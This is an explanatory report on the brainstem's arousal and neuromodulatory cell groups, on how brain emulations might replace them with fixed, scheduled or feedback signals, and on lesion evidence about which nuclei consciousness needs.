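# Replacing the brainstem's arousal and neuromodulatory systems with simple signals in brain emulations

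## What are the brainstem arousal systems, and why might an emulation leave them out?

The brainstem is the stalk of tissue that joins the brain to the spinal cord. Several small groups of cells in its upper part, and in the hypothalamus and basal forebrain just above it, send long fibres up into the rest of the brain and keep it awake. Neuroscientists call these groups the ascending arousal system. Most of the cells release chemicals such as noradrenaline, serotonin, dopamine and acetylcholine, which change how other neurons respond and so affect attention, mood and learning as well as wakefulness.

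A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's outputs by carrying out the same internal causal processes. Nobody has built one of a human brain. Anyone who tried would have to either model the arousal system's cells and their chemistry in detail or replace them with a few numbers that make the rest of the model behave as if it were awake. It is an open question whether the simpler kind of emulation could be conscious and, if so, whether it could feel pain or pleasure.

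### The cell groups

The idea of an arousal system came from the study of encephalitis lethargica, a viral illness that left many patients in prolonged sleep. In 1930 the neurologist Constantin von Economo traced the illness to damage in the upper brainstem and the back of the hypothalamus, and proposed that a system rising from the brainstem maintains wakefulness. Nearly two decades later, Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun stimulated the reticular formation, a loose net of neurons that runs through the core of the brainstem, in cats. The large, slow waves of the cortex's electrical activity gave way to the small, fast waves typical of waking. According to *When does consciousness arise?* (2026), the lasting lesson of this work was that the brain generates cortical activation itself, without depending on the senses.

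Physiologists at first equated the arousal system with the reticular formation. Later in the century, stains that identified cells by their chemistry shifted attention to distinct nuclei (clusters of neurons) scattered inside and outside the reticular formation. More recently, tracing and light-stimulation experiments have shifted the emphasis again, towards glutamate-releasing cells in and near the parabrachial nucleus, as *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of Disorders of Consciousness and Potential Therapeutic Targets* (2026) describes. This is awkward for anyone building an emulation, because the list of cells to replace has changed twice in eighty years and may change again.

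Schwartz and Roth (2008), in *Neurophysiology of Sleep and Wakefulness*, trace two routes upward from the junction of the midbrain, the top part of the brainstem, with the pons below it. One route runs to the thalamus, through which most sensory signals reach the cortex. The other passes through the hypothalamus and basal forebrain to the cortex itself. These are the main groups that feed them:

| Cell group | Place | Main transmitter | Main targets |
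|---|---|---|---|
| Locus coeruleus | Pons, beside the fourth ventricle | Noradrenaline | Cortex, hippocampus, basal ganglia, brainstem, spinal cord |
| Upper raphe nuclei (dorsal and median) | Midline of the midbrain and upper pons | Serotonin | Forebrain, brainstem |
| Pedunculopontine and laterodorsal tegmental nuclei | Junction of pons and midbrain | Acetylcholine | Thalamus, basal ganglia, basal forebrain |
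| Basal forebrain nuclei | Underside of the forebrain | Acetylcholine, GABA | Cortex, hippocampus, amygdala |
| Ventral tegmental area and nearby dopamine cells | Midbrain | Dopamine | Basal ganglia, prefrontal cortex |
| Parabrachial nucleus | Upper pons | Glutamate | Basal forebrain, thalamus |

The hypothalamus adds cells that release histamine, and others that release orexin, a peptide that people with narcolepsy largely lack.

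The locus coeruleus shows how small these groups are. More than 95 per cent of its neurons make noradrenaline, according to *The role of noradrenaline in cognition and cognitive disorders*, and they supply it to the forebrain. Counts of these neurons in humans vary. *Regenerating Locus Coeruleus‐Norepinephrine (LC‐NE) Function* (2025) gives 20,000 to 50,000, while *The mechanistic link between selective vulnerability of the locus coeruleus and neurodegeneration* cites an average of 98,000 in about 13 cubic millimetres. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, so even the highest figure is little more than one neuron in a million.

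The raphe nuclei lie along the brainstem's midline. The lower ones project to the cerebellum and spinal cord and matter less here. The dorsal raphe, the best known of the upper ones, sits inside the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region also involved in pain and defence. According to *Role of the Dorsal Raphe Nucleus in Pain Processing* (2024), about two-thirds of its neurons make serotonin and a quarter make GABA, and the rest include dopamine, glutamate and peptide cells.

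Acetylcholine comes from cells in the brainstem and the basal forebrain. In the human brainstem, Mesulam (1989) mapped two overlapping groups of these cells, one centred on the pedunculopontine nucleus and the other on the laterodorsal tegmental nucleus. Anatomists still disagree about exactly where these nuclei end. The basal forebrain group is larger. Its main nucleus, the nucleus basalis of Meynert, has about 200,000 neurons in each hemisphere, according to *Vascular dementia and the cholinergic pathways*. Not every cell in these nuclei makes acetylcholine, and in two smaller ones, the medial septum and part of the diagonal band, only about 3,200 of 20,000 do. In adult primates, the basal forebrain cells are the cortex's only source of acetylcholine, whereas rats and cats also have some cells in the cortex that can make it. *Is There a Canonical Cortical Circuit for the Cholinergic System?*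 reviews these differences, which mean that findings in rodents may not carry over directly to primates.

A few cells can reach a long way. A mouse's brain is not much more than a centimetre long, but the four neurons traced in *Complete morphologies of basal forebrain cholinergic neurons in the mouse* each had between 11 and 49 centimetres of axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output.

The dopamine cells of the ventral tegmental area are better known for their role in reward and motivation. In *Multimodal MRI reveals brainstem connections* (2024), Brian Edlow of Massachusetts General Hospital and his colleagues also assign them a role in arousal. They traced fibre pathways in three donated human brains and compared them with scans of living people at rest. They identified the ventral tegmental area as a hub between the arousal nuclei and the cortical network that researchers associate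 with self-awareness. The scans of living people show which regions' activity rises and falls together, but not which region drives which, so "hub" describes a position in the network more than a proven function.

### Fast transmission and neuromodulation

Most moment-to-moment signaling in the brain is fast transmission from one particular cell to another. An electrical pulse, or spike, travels down an axon to a synapse, a narrow gap between two cells. The axon's ending releases glutamate or GABA, which opens channels in the next cell within milliseconds. Glutamate makes that cell more likely to fire, and GABA makes it less likely.

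A neuromodulator usually binds to a receptor that doesn't open a channel itself but starts a chain of reactions inside the receiving cell. The effects build up more slowly and last longer than a single synaptic event, and they change how the cell responds to fast incoming signals. They often change the cell's gain, meaning how strongly its output changes when its input changes. *Research progress on the role of the locus coeruleus in cognitive function* (2026) describes an inverted-U relation between noradrenaline dose and benefit, in which attention and working memory suffer when there is too little or too much.

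Bacon, Pickering and Mellor followed this chain in slices of mouse hippocampus, a structure important for memory, in *Noradrenaline Release from Locus Coeruleus Terminals in the Hippocampus Enhances Excitation-Spike Coupling* (2020). They used a virus to make the noradrenaline cells of the locus coeruleus sensitive to light, so that flashes of light released noradrenaline from the cells' fibres in the slice. They stimulated the ordinary glutamate input to a hippocampal neuron at a strength that made it fire about half the time. After ten minutes of flashes at one per second, roughly the steady firing rate of locus coeruleus cells, the same input made the neuron fire 69 per cent of the time, a rise of about 42 per cent over its baseline. There was no such rise in slices without the light-sensitive protein, or in slices treated with propranolol, a drug that blocks beta-adrenoceptors, one of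 the three main families of noradrenaline receptor.

The excitatory and inhibitory currents reaching the neuron had not changed, but the neuron now needed less electrical charge to set off a spike. This is consistent with noradrenaline acting on potassium channels, through which a cell loses charge as it approaches its firing threshold. A spike in the brainstem therefore leads to the release of noradrenaline in the hippocampus, which acts through a beta-adrenoceptor to make the neuron easier to excite, without carrying any specific information to it. On this evidence, it seems reasonable to replace the noradrenaline with a number that lowers the firing threshold.

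The same experiments give a reason for caution, because noradrenaline washed over the slice did not act exactly like noradrenaline released by the fibres. At a comparable concentration, the wash also weakened a slow current that normally quiets a neuron after it has fired, while release from the fibres did not affect that current. Natural release evidently reaches only some parts of a cell, whereas a uniform bath reaches all of them. The effect also depends on the receptor. Alpha-2 receptors can make a neuron harder to excite. *Noradrenaline Modulates the Membrane Potential and Holding Current* reports that beta-1 receptors in the prefrontal cortex work through a different channel from the ones that Bacon and colleagues suspect in the hippocampus.

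Much noradrenaline travels by volume transmission, in which it leaves swellings along the axon and drifts through the fluid between cells to a receptor, without crossing a synapse. In the prefrontal cortex, only 10 to 20 per cent of these swellings form synaptic junctions with the main excitatory cells, according to *The Nature of Noradrenergic Volume Transmission From Locus Coeruleus*. Researchers also examined 745 swellings around one sensory nucleus of the brainstem, and none of the 180 near cell bodies formed anything like a synapse.

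The division between fast transmission and neuromodulation is useful but imprecise. Dorsal raphe neurons can release glutamate along with serotonin. One family of acetylcholine receptors consists of fast ion channels. The parabrachial cells that now seem important for arousal use glutamate, the main fast transmitter. Replacing all these nuclei with slowly changing numbers would therefore remove some fast signals too.

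### Arousal, awareness and affect

Doctors commonly follow the neurologists Fred Plum and Jerome Posner in dividing consciousness into arousal and content. Arousal is how awake and responsive someone is. Content, or awareness, is what the person is conscious of.

Brain injury can separate wakefulness from awareness. A patient in a coma shows neither, and only reflexes remain. A patient in a vegetative state, which doctors now also call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, has periods of wakefulness but gives no sign of awareness of self or surroundings. A patient in the minimally conscious state shows signs of awareness intermittently, and may follow an object with the eyes or obey a command on one occasion but not the next. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* (2025) defines all three conditions in these terms. Because the definitions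 are based on behaviour, a patient diagnosed as vegetative may have awareness that doctors have not detected.

Dreaming separates them the other way round. A dreamer is asleep and barely responds to the room, yet has experiences that can be vivid. The arousal nuclei do not simply shut down to allow this. In rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, the noradrenaline, serotonin and histamine cells are almost silent, Schwartz and Roth report, while acetylcholine cells in the brainstem and basal forebrain fire about as busily as in active waking. So people regularly have experiences while several of these systems are close to off. It does not follow that experience needs none of them, because acetylcholine is plentiful throughout. (Permanent loss of a nucleus, through injury or disease, is a separate body of evidence.)

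Affect needs a separate term, covering felt states that are good or bad for the one who has them, such as pain, fear, hunger and pleasure. The clinical scheme classes emotional reactions as content, along with perceptions and thoughts, which does little harm when sorting patients. But a person reading with a toothache can be as awake as they would be without it, and may be aware of the same page, while also suffering. Bedside tests are a poor guide to this difference. For example, reaching towards the site of a painful stimulus counts as a sign of minimal consciousness, but it shows that the patient has located the stimulus, not how much it hurts. There is also some reason to think that affect does not always depend on the cortex, since even severe damage confined to the cortex can leave emotional responses in place.

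### Emulation and the reasons to simplify

This report uses the definition of emulation in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which comes from the roadmap that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008. In their usage, a simulation matches a system's outputs but may not reproduce its internal processes, while an emulation matches the outputs because it runs the same causal processes "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will probably make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was gone.

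Whether a model counts as an emulation depends on the chosen level of detail. Suppose a model reproduces every cortical neuron but represents the locus coeruleus as one number. At the level of single cells, it emulates the cortex and at best simulates the locus coeruleus. At a coarser level, where only the amount of noradrenaline matters, it might pass as an emulation of both. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on their treatment of neuromodulation, from none, through a single modulator and then several, up to interacting systems with feedback. The biological arousal system belongs at the top of that scale. Its nuclei and a group of sleep-promoting cells in the hypothalamus inhibit each other, so the system switches between waking and sleep and spends little time in between. The grades measure closeness to biology, however, and they expressly leave consciousness aside, so a low grade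 does not show that a model feels nothing.

Leaving out the cells of the arousal nuclei would save little computing power. The groups counted above contain some hundreds of thousands of neurons, and even a million would be a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion. Modeling their effects on other neurons is harder, because a detailed model needs data on which receptors each target neuron carries, how far the chemical drifts before it reaches them, and what it does once it binds. Most of these data do not exist for any mammalian brain. An emulator can do without them by using a global setting, a single number that changes a property of many model neurons at once.

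Recording does not easily fill the gap. Large-scale methods track the electrical activity of neurons, directly or through the calcium that enters them when they fire. Sensors for neuromodulators exist, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that these sensors cover only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulatory signals in the brains they survey.

Wiring diagrams are not much more help. To make one, researchers slice a preserved brain very thinly, image the slices with an electron microscope and trace which neurons form synapses with which. The images show little about which transmitter a cell releases or which receptors its neighbours carry. There is also no synapse to trace where a swelling on an axon releases noradrenaline into the surrounding fluid, so the diagram includes the axon but leaves most of the cells it influences off its list of contacts. Expansion microscopy, which enlarges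 the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve fine detail, keeps molecular labels in place and may eventually provide some of the missing chemical information. For now, most brain models largely leave out neuromodulation.

Someone building an emulation therefore has strong practical reasons to replace the arousal nuclei with simple signals, but those reasons don't bear on whether the result would have a mind. Whether it would be conscious at all, supposing that a computer model of a brain can be, is a separate question from whether it would have affect, meaning that things could go well or badly for it from its own point of view. Some think the brainstem only switches the cortex on, in which case a signal that does the switching might be enough for both consciousness and affect. Others think some of these nuclei help to make up feeling itself, in which case the same emulation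 might see and think without anything feeling good or bad to it.

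## What would it mean to replace a nucleus with a simple signal?

A builder who leaves the cells of an arousal nucleus out of an emulation has to replace them with something, such as a constant or a signal that varies over time. The alternative is to model every cell. Simpler replacements discard more of what the nucleus does. Whether that matters depends on how much the rest of the brain relies on what is missing.

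Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation describes a condition for safe simplification called scale separation, in which a system's large-scale behaviour is insensitive to its small-scale details. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser grows and decays without following each atom because lasers meet this condition. They can't do the same for a turbulent fluid, where small-scale details affect the larger flow. A number can replace a nucleus if the brain has the same separation as the laser, so that nothing downstream depends on which cell of the nucleus fired or exactly when.

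Sandberg and Bostrom did not claim to know where the brain's cut-off lies. In an informal poll at their workshop, most participants favoured levels 4 to 6 on an eleven-level scale. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons, level 5 adds the state of modulation in each cell, and level 6 adds the concentrations of transmitters. The participants thus disagreed about whether an emulation needs modulation states and transmitter concentrations, the details at issue here.

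### What the signal acts on

Many brain models use a curve that relates a neuron's output to its input:

output = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(I − θ)))

Here I is the input, θ is the threshold and g is the gain. The output lies between 0 and 1, and can represent either a firing rate as a fraction of its maximum or the probability of firing. The output is one half when I = θ, and the slope there is g/4, so a higher gain makes the curve steeper. Hugh Wilson and Jack Cowan used a curve of this shape in 1972 to model whole populations of neurons. Such curves are still common, according to *Rosetta Stone of Neural Mass Models* (2025), a guide to models that describe populations by their averages.

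With θ = 0.5 and g = 4, inputs of 0.4 and 0.6 produce outputs of about 0.40 and 0.60, a difference of 0.20. At g = 20, the same inputs produce about 0.12 and 0.88, a difference of 0.76. The gain carries no information about either input, but raising it makes the neuron respond far more strongly to the larger input than to the smaller.

A neuromodulator can also move the threshold. The hippocampal neurons in Bacon and colleagues' experiment fired about half the time before noradrenaline release and 69 per cent of the time during it. A change of gain would hardly affect such neurons, because at I = θ the output is one half whatever the value of g. Lowering θ from 0.5 to 0.3, with I = 0.5 and g = 4, gives 69 per cent. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a model in which drugs and sleep instead alter how long synaptic currents last and how excitable the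 cells are. Before choosing a value, a builder therefore needs to find out which property to change in which cells, by recording the cells' responses at several input strengths, with and without the neuromodulator.

### From a constant to every cell

The table lists the main options, from crudest to finest. The signal m ranges from 0 to 1, and r is the density of the relevant receptor in a region.

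| Replacement | What the model computes | What it discards | What the builder must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed setting | Nothing new after the start, since m is constant | All changes in arousal | One typical strength of the neuromodulator's effect |
| Signal on a timetable | m from the time of day | Any response to events | The usual daily course of the nucleus's activity |
| Feedback signal | m from current brain activity and bodily state | Differences between regions and between cells of the nucleus | What drives the nucleus, how strongly and how fast |
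| Receptor-weighted signal | A gain for each region, from m and r | Differences between cells of the nucleus | Receptor density in every region |
| Several channels per nucleus | A few separate signals, each with its own targets | Differences between cells in the same channel | Which cells fire together and where each group projects |
| Every neuron | Each cell's spikes and the chemicals it releases | Molecular detail inside the cells | Each cell's inputs, branches, transmitters and firing properties |

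A fixed setting may be adequate for a short run. Someone sitting quietly for a minute probably doesn't change much in arousal, so a model of that minute could treat m as constant. A fixed setting fails over a day because the emulation never sleeps. Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria for success reflect this difference. They require a "functional" emulation to produce a substantial range of typical brain activity, such as a waking state or a slow-wave sleep state. The next grade requires the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species.

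A timetable is an easy way to restore sleep. The builder might set m to 1 for sixteen hours and 0.2 for eight, or use a smoother curve taken from recordings. But the emulation would then become drowsy at eleven at night even in an emergency, such as a simulated house fire.

A feedback signal removes this problem. Its simplest form is:

τ dm/dt = −m + h(brain activity, bodily state)

The function h gives the level appropriate to the current situation, and m moves towards that level at a speed set by the time constant τ. Suppose τ is ten seconds and a loud noise raises h from 0.2 to 1. After ten seconds, m has risen 63 per cent of the way, to about 0.71. Wilson and Cowan used an equation of the same form for the firing rate of a population of neurons, so adding a feedback signal takes about as much computation as adding one more population to the model.

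Even a single feedback signal can settle at either of two levels, because m affects brain activity and brain activity affects h. If the loop as a whole makes h equal to 1/(1 + exp(−10(m − 0.5))), the signal settles near 0.01 or near 0.99, depending on where it starts. It stays in between only if it starts at exactly 0.5. This is a crude version of the real system's switch between sleep and waking, and a builder could get it without modeling individual cells.

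The hard part is finding h. Recording a nucleus during an animal's normal behavior shows what its activity correlates with, but many different functions could fit the same recording. Zanichelli and colleagues make this point about brain models generally, and argue for experiments that disturb the system and measure the effects. The bodily inputs are also a problem, because hormones, blood chemistry and signals from the organs all influence a living brain, and an emulation has none of these unless someone simulates them. It is still unclear whether a generic body would be enough or the emulation would need one close to the original.

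All of these versions apply the same gain everywhere. Real regions differ in how many receptors they have, and a receptor-weighted signal takes this into account. Let

g = 4(1 + 4rm)

and set m = 1. A region with r = 1 has a gain of 20, and its outputs for inputs of 0.4 and 0.6 differ by 0.76, as before. A region with r = 0.25 has a gain of only 8, and its outputs differ by about 0.38. A uniform gain of 20 would double the second region's response to the difference. A compromise of 14 would be wrong for both, giving 0.60 in each.

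*Rosetta Stone of Neural Mass Models* recommends something similar for models without neuromodulatory nuclei. Modelers can use gains and background inputs as proxies for the missing nuclei and set them region by region from maps of receptors and gene expression. They can also fit the values until the model reproduces known changes of state, such as those that drugs cause. Fitting is easier than measuring but less informative, because incorrect values can also reproduce those changes.

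The equation above still simplifies the receptors. It assumes that more of them always means more gain, whereas some noradrenaline receptors make a neuron harder to excite. A better version would give each receptor type its own density and its own sign. Another limitation is that one signal moves every region's gain up or down together. If part of a nucleus can act on the prefrontal cortex while the rest stays quiet, the model needs several channels, perhaps m₁, m₂ and m₃, each with its own version of h and its own list of targets. (How many channels the real nuclei have is a matter of active research.)

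The order of the table is a little misleading, because a builder can include receptor weighting without feedback, or feedback without receptor weighting. Receptor weighting concerns where a signal acts, and feedback concerns what controls it. An emulation with an excellent receptor map and a fixed m would get the differences between regions right for one level of arousal, but would stay at that level whatever happened.

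Computing power is not the obstacle for the most detailed models in the table. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion spiking neurons on 18,432 nodes of a supercomputer. Its wiring comes from MRI scans, which show the large fibre bundles but not individual synapses, so it shows that a simulation of this size is possible but does not emulate any particular person's brain. A model could leave out the arousal nuclei and still count as "whole brain" by the standard of Zanichelli and colleagues, who require at least 90 per cent of the brain's neurons.

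Modelling every neuron in the nucleus doesn't determine how the emulation handles its effects on other brain regions, either. A builder could simulate each cell of the locus coeruleus in detail, add up their spikes and use the total to set one gain for the whole cortex. Most of the added detail would be lost before it reached the cortex.

### Three theories of neuromodulators as parameters

The idea of treating a neuromodulator as a number came from neuroscience, not brain emulation. The theories built on it show how much a few numbers can explain.

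Servan-Schreiber, Printz and Cohen (1990), in *A Network Model of Catecholamine Effects*, used the gain curve to represent noradrenaline and dopamine. They first showed that raising a single unit's gain doesn't help it detect a signal. A steeper curve pushes the outputs apart, but each input still has exactly one output, so if noise has mixed up inputs with and without a signal, their outputs are mixed up too. In the example above, a cut-off at 0.5 separates the two outputs equally well at g = 4 and g = 20.

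The gain starts to matter when the output goes to a second unit that has its own noise. Suppose this noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. A cut-off halfway between the two outputs then gives the wrong answer about 31 per cent of the time if they are 0.20 apart, but only about 3 per cent of the time if they are 0.76 apart. The brain passes most signals through many noisy stages, so a change in gain that doesn't help one cell on its own can still help the brain as a whole.

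They then trained a small network on a standard attention test, in which people watch a stream of letters and respond whenever a letter repeats. They adjusted the noise and the response threshold until the network missed 13.0 per cent of targets, close to the 11.7 per cent that people on a placebo missed. Raising the gain from 1.0 to 1.1 cut misses to 6.6 per cent and left false alarms almost unchanged. People who took methylphenidate, a stimulant that increases noradrenaline and dopamine signalling, missed 5.5 per cent.

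This is a good result for a ten per cent change in one number, although it concerns a single task. The model uses the same gain in all forty intermediate and output units, and the experimenters set it by hand to one of two values. It also combines noradrenaline and dopamine in one parameter and leaves out the chemistry by which either changes a cell. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggested that constant high gain might make behaviour stereotyped, suppress weak signals that matter, and use more energy. If they are right, there is no single best value for a builder to choose.

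Kenji Doya's theory of 2002 covers more chemicals. It draws on reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from reward. In a 1999 abstract for the Japanese research institute ATR, Doya had observed that artificial learners of the time worked mainly in laboratories, while even primitive animals adjust to new surroundings without a supervisor. The artificial ones needed an expert to tune the settings of their learning rules, and Doya suggested that neuromodulators do the tuning in animals. OIST's *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, teaching material from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, sets out the proposal:

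- Dopamine carries the reward prediction error, the gap between the reward an animal expected and what it got.
- Serotonin sets the discount factor γ, which determines how much future rewards count. An agent looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so γ = 0.9 means about ten steps and γ = 0.99 about a hundred.
- Acetylcholine sets the learning rate α. The agent in effect averages over its last 1/α experiences, or the last ten if α = 0.1.
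- Noradrenaline sets the inverse temperature β, which determines how reliably the agent picks the action it values most.

The last of these is the gain curve applied to choosing between actions. If two actions differ in value by d, the chance of choosing the better one is 1/(1 + exp(−βd)). When d is 0.2, that chance is 69 per cent at β = 4 and 98 per cent at β = 20. A low β makes the agent explore, and a high β makes it stick with what seems best.

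Later findings fit this scheme only in part. Serotonin cells in the dorsal raphe fire more while rats wait for food or water, and stimulating them makes animals more willing to wait, as the theory predicts. But the same cells also seem to be involved in changing choices when the rewards switch, and Grossman and colleagues proposed in 2021 that they help to set the learning rate, a role the scheme gives to acetylcholine. *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning* describes a test in 102 people of whether dopamine and noradrenaline adjust the learning rate too. *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine* (2002) proposes instead that serotonin's steady level tracks the average rate of reward. Researchers have linked short bursts of firing in the locus coeruleus, which releases noradrenaline, to sticking with the best option, and a high steady rate to exploring others. If both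 links are right, no single measure of the amount of noradrenaline can supply β.

Doya's theory is also about animals that are already awake. It doesn't explain sleep, how these chemicals act on the body, or how the same setting might have different effects in different brain regions. One of its four quantities, the prediction error, is not a slow setting, because the agent has to compute it anew at each event.

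The third theory, proposed in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention* (Yu and Dayan, 2005), is that acetylcholine tracks expected uncertainty and noradrenaline tracks unexpected uncertainty. Someone who follows the weather forecast knows that it is sometimes wrong, which is expected uncertainty. If the forecasts suddenly become much worse, perhaps because of El Niño, the person faces unexpected uncertainty and has reason to look for another source.

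They worked this out for a task in which several coloured arrows appear and then a target on the left or right. One colour predicts the target's side with a certain reliability, and the others are irrelevant. From time to time the experimenter changes the relevant colour without warning. In the model, acetylcholine (ACh) is the estimated chance that the relevant arrow is wrong, and noradrenaline (NE, for norepinephrine) is the doubt about whether it is still the relevant one. When an arrow points the wrong way, the model has to decide whether this was an ordinary miss or a sign that the rules have changed. It concludes that they have changed if

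NE > ACh / (0.5 + ACh)

The threshold is about 0.02 when the arrow is wrong 1 per cent of the time, so a little doubt is enough. It rises to about 0.38 when the arrow is wrong 30 per cent of the time.

Under this rule, halving noradrenaline in the simulation made the model keep using the old colour after a change, while halving acetylcholine made it detect changes that had not happened. Halving both did less harm than halving either one alone, because each loss partly offset the other. Consistent with this, a drug that lowers noradrenaline can relieve memory deficits in rats with damage to the acetylcholine system. A builder who tuned each neuromodulator separately would miss this interaction.

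Yu and Dayan say their model omits much, including the control of sleep and waking, bodily functions and some aspects of alertness. They note that acetylcholine cells in the nucleus basalis behave differently from one another and have specific targets, so one number may not be enough to represent them, while the cells of the locus coeruleus appeared more uniform. The model also leaves out fast bursts of noradrenaline. Dayan and Yu treat these separately in *Norepinephrine and Neural Interrupts*, as signals that interrupt what the brain is doing.

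### Why a feedback signal differs in kind

Replacing a fixed setting with a feedback signal does more than improve accuracy. Suppose someone applies Yu and Dayan's rule with noradrenaline frozen at 0.2. While acetylcholine stays near 0.01, noradrenaline is above the threshold and the model infers on every trial that the rules have changed. While acetylcholine stays near 0.3, the model never infers a change, even if the arrow it relies on has become useless. No other constant would solve the problem, because the noradrenaline level is supposed to depend on what has just happened.

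The same is true of arousal. Imagine two emulations of one person, both with m = 0.7 at this moment. In the first, m is fixed, while in the second it has reached 0.7 by feedback. Their brains respond identically to the next input. Then each hears someone scream in the next room. Both register the sound, since fast transmission works in both, and both may work out that somebody is in danger. But the scream raises m only in the second emulation, increasing the gain of neurons across its brain and changing how it responds to everything afterwards. The first can recognise an emergency without becoming more alert. Exhaustion or relief wouldn't change its arousal either.

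The emulation's circumstances cannot alter a fixed setting, even if the builder measures its value perfectly, uses a different value for each region and adds ten more neuromodulators. A crude feedback signal lets the emulation's situation change its state, though it may get the size and timing of the change wrong.

A harder case falls between the two. A builder could run the emulation with feedback, record every value of m, and then run it again from the same starting point with the recording in place of the feedback. Given the same inputs (and the same random numbers, if it uses any), the second run would match the first at every step. But the recording is only a very detailed timetable, so the two versions would behave differently under other conditions. If the scream came a minute later, m would still rise at the old time, before the scream. In the replayed version, nothing in the brain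 or body causes m to change, so this version simulates the nucleus without emulating it.

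## Which of these systems can be lost without losing consciousness?

Physiologists have been removing parts of the arousal system for about ninety years, first by cutting the brainstem and later by poisoning particular cells or deleting genes. If an animal or a person stays conscious without a given nucleus, an emulation presumably doesn't need a detailed model of it just to be conscious. A cut across the upper brainstem causes coma, but almost every attempt to remove a single cell group or chemical leaves the animal awake.

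Most of this evidence concerns wakefulness, which researchers usually score from video, muscle activity and the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the cortex's electrical activity. But an animal that is awake does not necessarily have experiences. Patients in a vegetative state, for example, have periods of wakefulness. The few cases in which people can report what they experience are therefore more important than their number suggests.

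### From the whole brainstem to the upper pons

In 1935 the Belgian physiologist Frédéric Bremer reported cutting through the midbrain of cats. Their EEG then showed large, slow waves like those of sleep. In other cats he cut lower down, between the brainstem and the spinal cord, and these cats still alternated between sleep and waking. Bremer thought that the brain needs sensory input to stay awake, and that the lower cut spared enough of the nerves of the head to supply it.

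Grady, Boes and Geerling (2022), in *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness*, trace how later experiments overturned this explanation. When Moruzzi and Magoun woke the cortex by stimulating the reticular formation in 1949, they found that damage to the core of the midbrain abolished the effect, while damage to its sides and underside did not. They concluded that they were not simply stimulating the main sensory pathway. Their method was crude, at 50 to 300 pulses a second, far faster than most brainstem neurons ever fire. Stimulation is also weaker evidence than removal, because stimulating various other brain regions, and even nerves outside the brain, can wake an animal too. Grady and colleagues therefore give more weight to evidence of what an animal cannot stay awake without.

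Cats fell into a coma after a cut just in front of the roots of the trigeminal nerve, which carries sensation from the face into the pons, but not after a cut just behind them. This fit Bremer's idea, but in 1958 Batini and colleagues tilted the cut so that it separated the trigeminal roots from the brain while sparing more of the tegmentum, the core of the brainstem. These cats stayed awake until a second lesion further forward put them in a coma. The crucial tissue therefore seemed to lie in the tegmentum near the top of the pons.

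A Japanese group came to the same area by accident, when a patient became comatose after an exploratory puncture of the brainstem. The group then pushed glass rods into the brainstems of awake cats and monkeys and found that damage on one side, next to the locus coeruleus, quickly caused coma.

Coma after a midbrain cut is not always permanent. Over the following month, some animals regained wake-like EEG activity and a daily rhythm, and rats seem to recover sooner than cats. People who survive a coma-causing stroke in this region often follow a similar course. Since a complete cut leaves the forebrain with no input from below, the forebrain itself must have adapted. An emulation built from a scan of a healthy brain would not have adapted this way, so unless its builder also simulated the adaptation, it would be in the same state as a cat on the first day after the cut.

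### Maps of coma in people

Parvizi and Damasio (2003), in *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, studied MRI scans of 47 people who had had a brainstem stroke. Nine of them had been in a coma. Of the 38 who had not, 29 had damage only outside the tegmentum, and the other nine had very small damage on one side of it. Seven of the nine coma patients had damage on both sides. The tegmental damage was in the pons alone in four of the nine, and included the upper pons and the midbrain in the other five.

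The area where most of the coma lesions overlapped contains the upper raphe nuclei, the locus coeruleus, the laterodorsal tegmental nucleus, the parabrachial nucleus, part of the reticular formation, and the fibres that run between them. A stroke kills all the tissue in its territory, so we can't tell from the overlap which nucleus mattered, or whether the loss of passing fibres caused the coma.

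*A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions* (Fischer et al., 2016) compared 12 brainstem lesions that caused coma with 24 that did not. Damage to a small area in or near the medial parabrachial nucleus distinguished the two groups. This area's activity is linked to that of two cortical regions, the anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate, which become disconnected from each other in patients with disorders of consciousness. *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* (2020) used scans of 1,000 healthy people to show that cortical injuries were more likely to cause loss of consciousness if they fell in areas whose activity tends to drop when activity in this brainstem area rises.

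Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, argues in a transcript from Mind Matters (2021) that damage to roughly two cubic millimetres of the brainstem's reticular core is enough to abolish consciousness. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (Solms, 2019) makes the more careful claim that the smallest brainstem lesions that cause coma lie in or near the parabrachial nuclei.

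Two cubic millimetres is a cube about 1.3 millimetres on a side. The human maps support the location but not the size. An area of overlap is normally smaller than the lesions that produce it, and most of Parvizi and Damasio's coma patients had damage on both sides of the brainstem, in several cases extending from the pons into the midbrain. Nine of their patients had very small, one-sided damage to the tegmentum and did not fall into a coma. The glass-rod experiments come closer to what Solms describes, but a rod severs fibres as well as killing cells, and the work has attracted little attention since. The safer claim is that damage in this small area distinguishes strokes that cause coma from strokes that do not, though it is unknown how little damage would be enough on its own.

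### Removing one chemical at a time

Noradrenaline seems less necessary for wakefulness than early lesion studies suggested. In 1973, Jones and colleagues destroyed a region of the cat's brainstem that includes the bundle of fibres running from the locus coeruleus to the cortex, and some of the cats then spent as little as 8 per cent of their time awake over two weeks. But the bundle also carries fibres from the parabrachial nucleus, and losing those could also have contributed. Another researcher injected the bundle in rats with a toxin aimed at noradrenaline and dopamine fibres. The rats were less active for a week, but they spent correspondingly more time quietly awake and seemed normal when the experimenter roused them.

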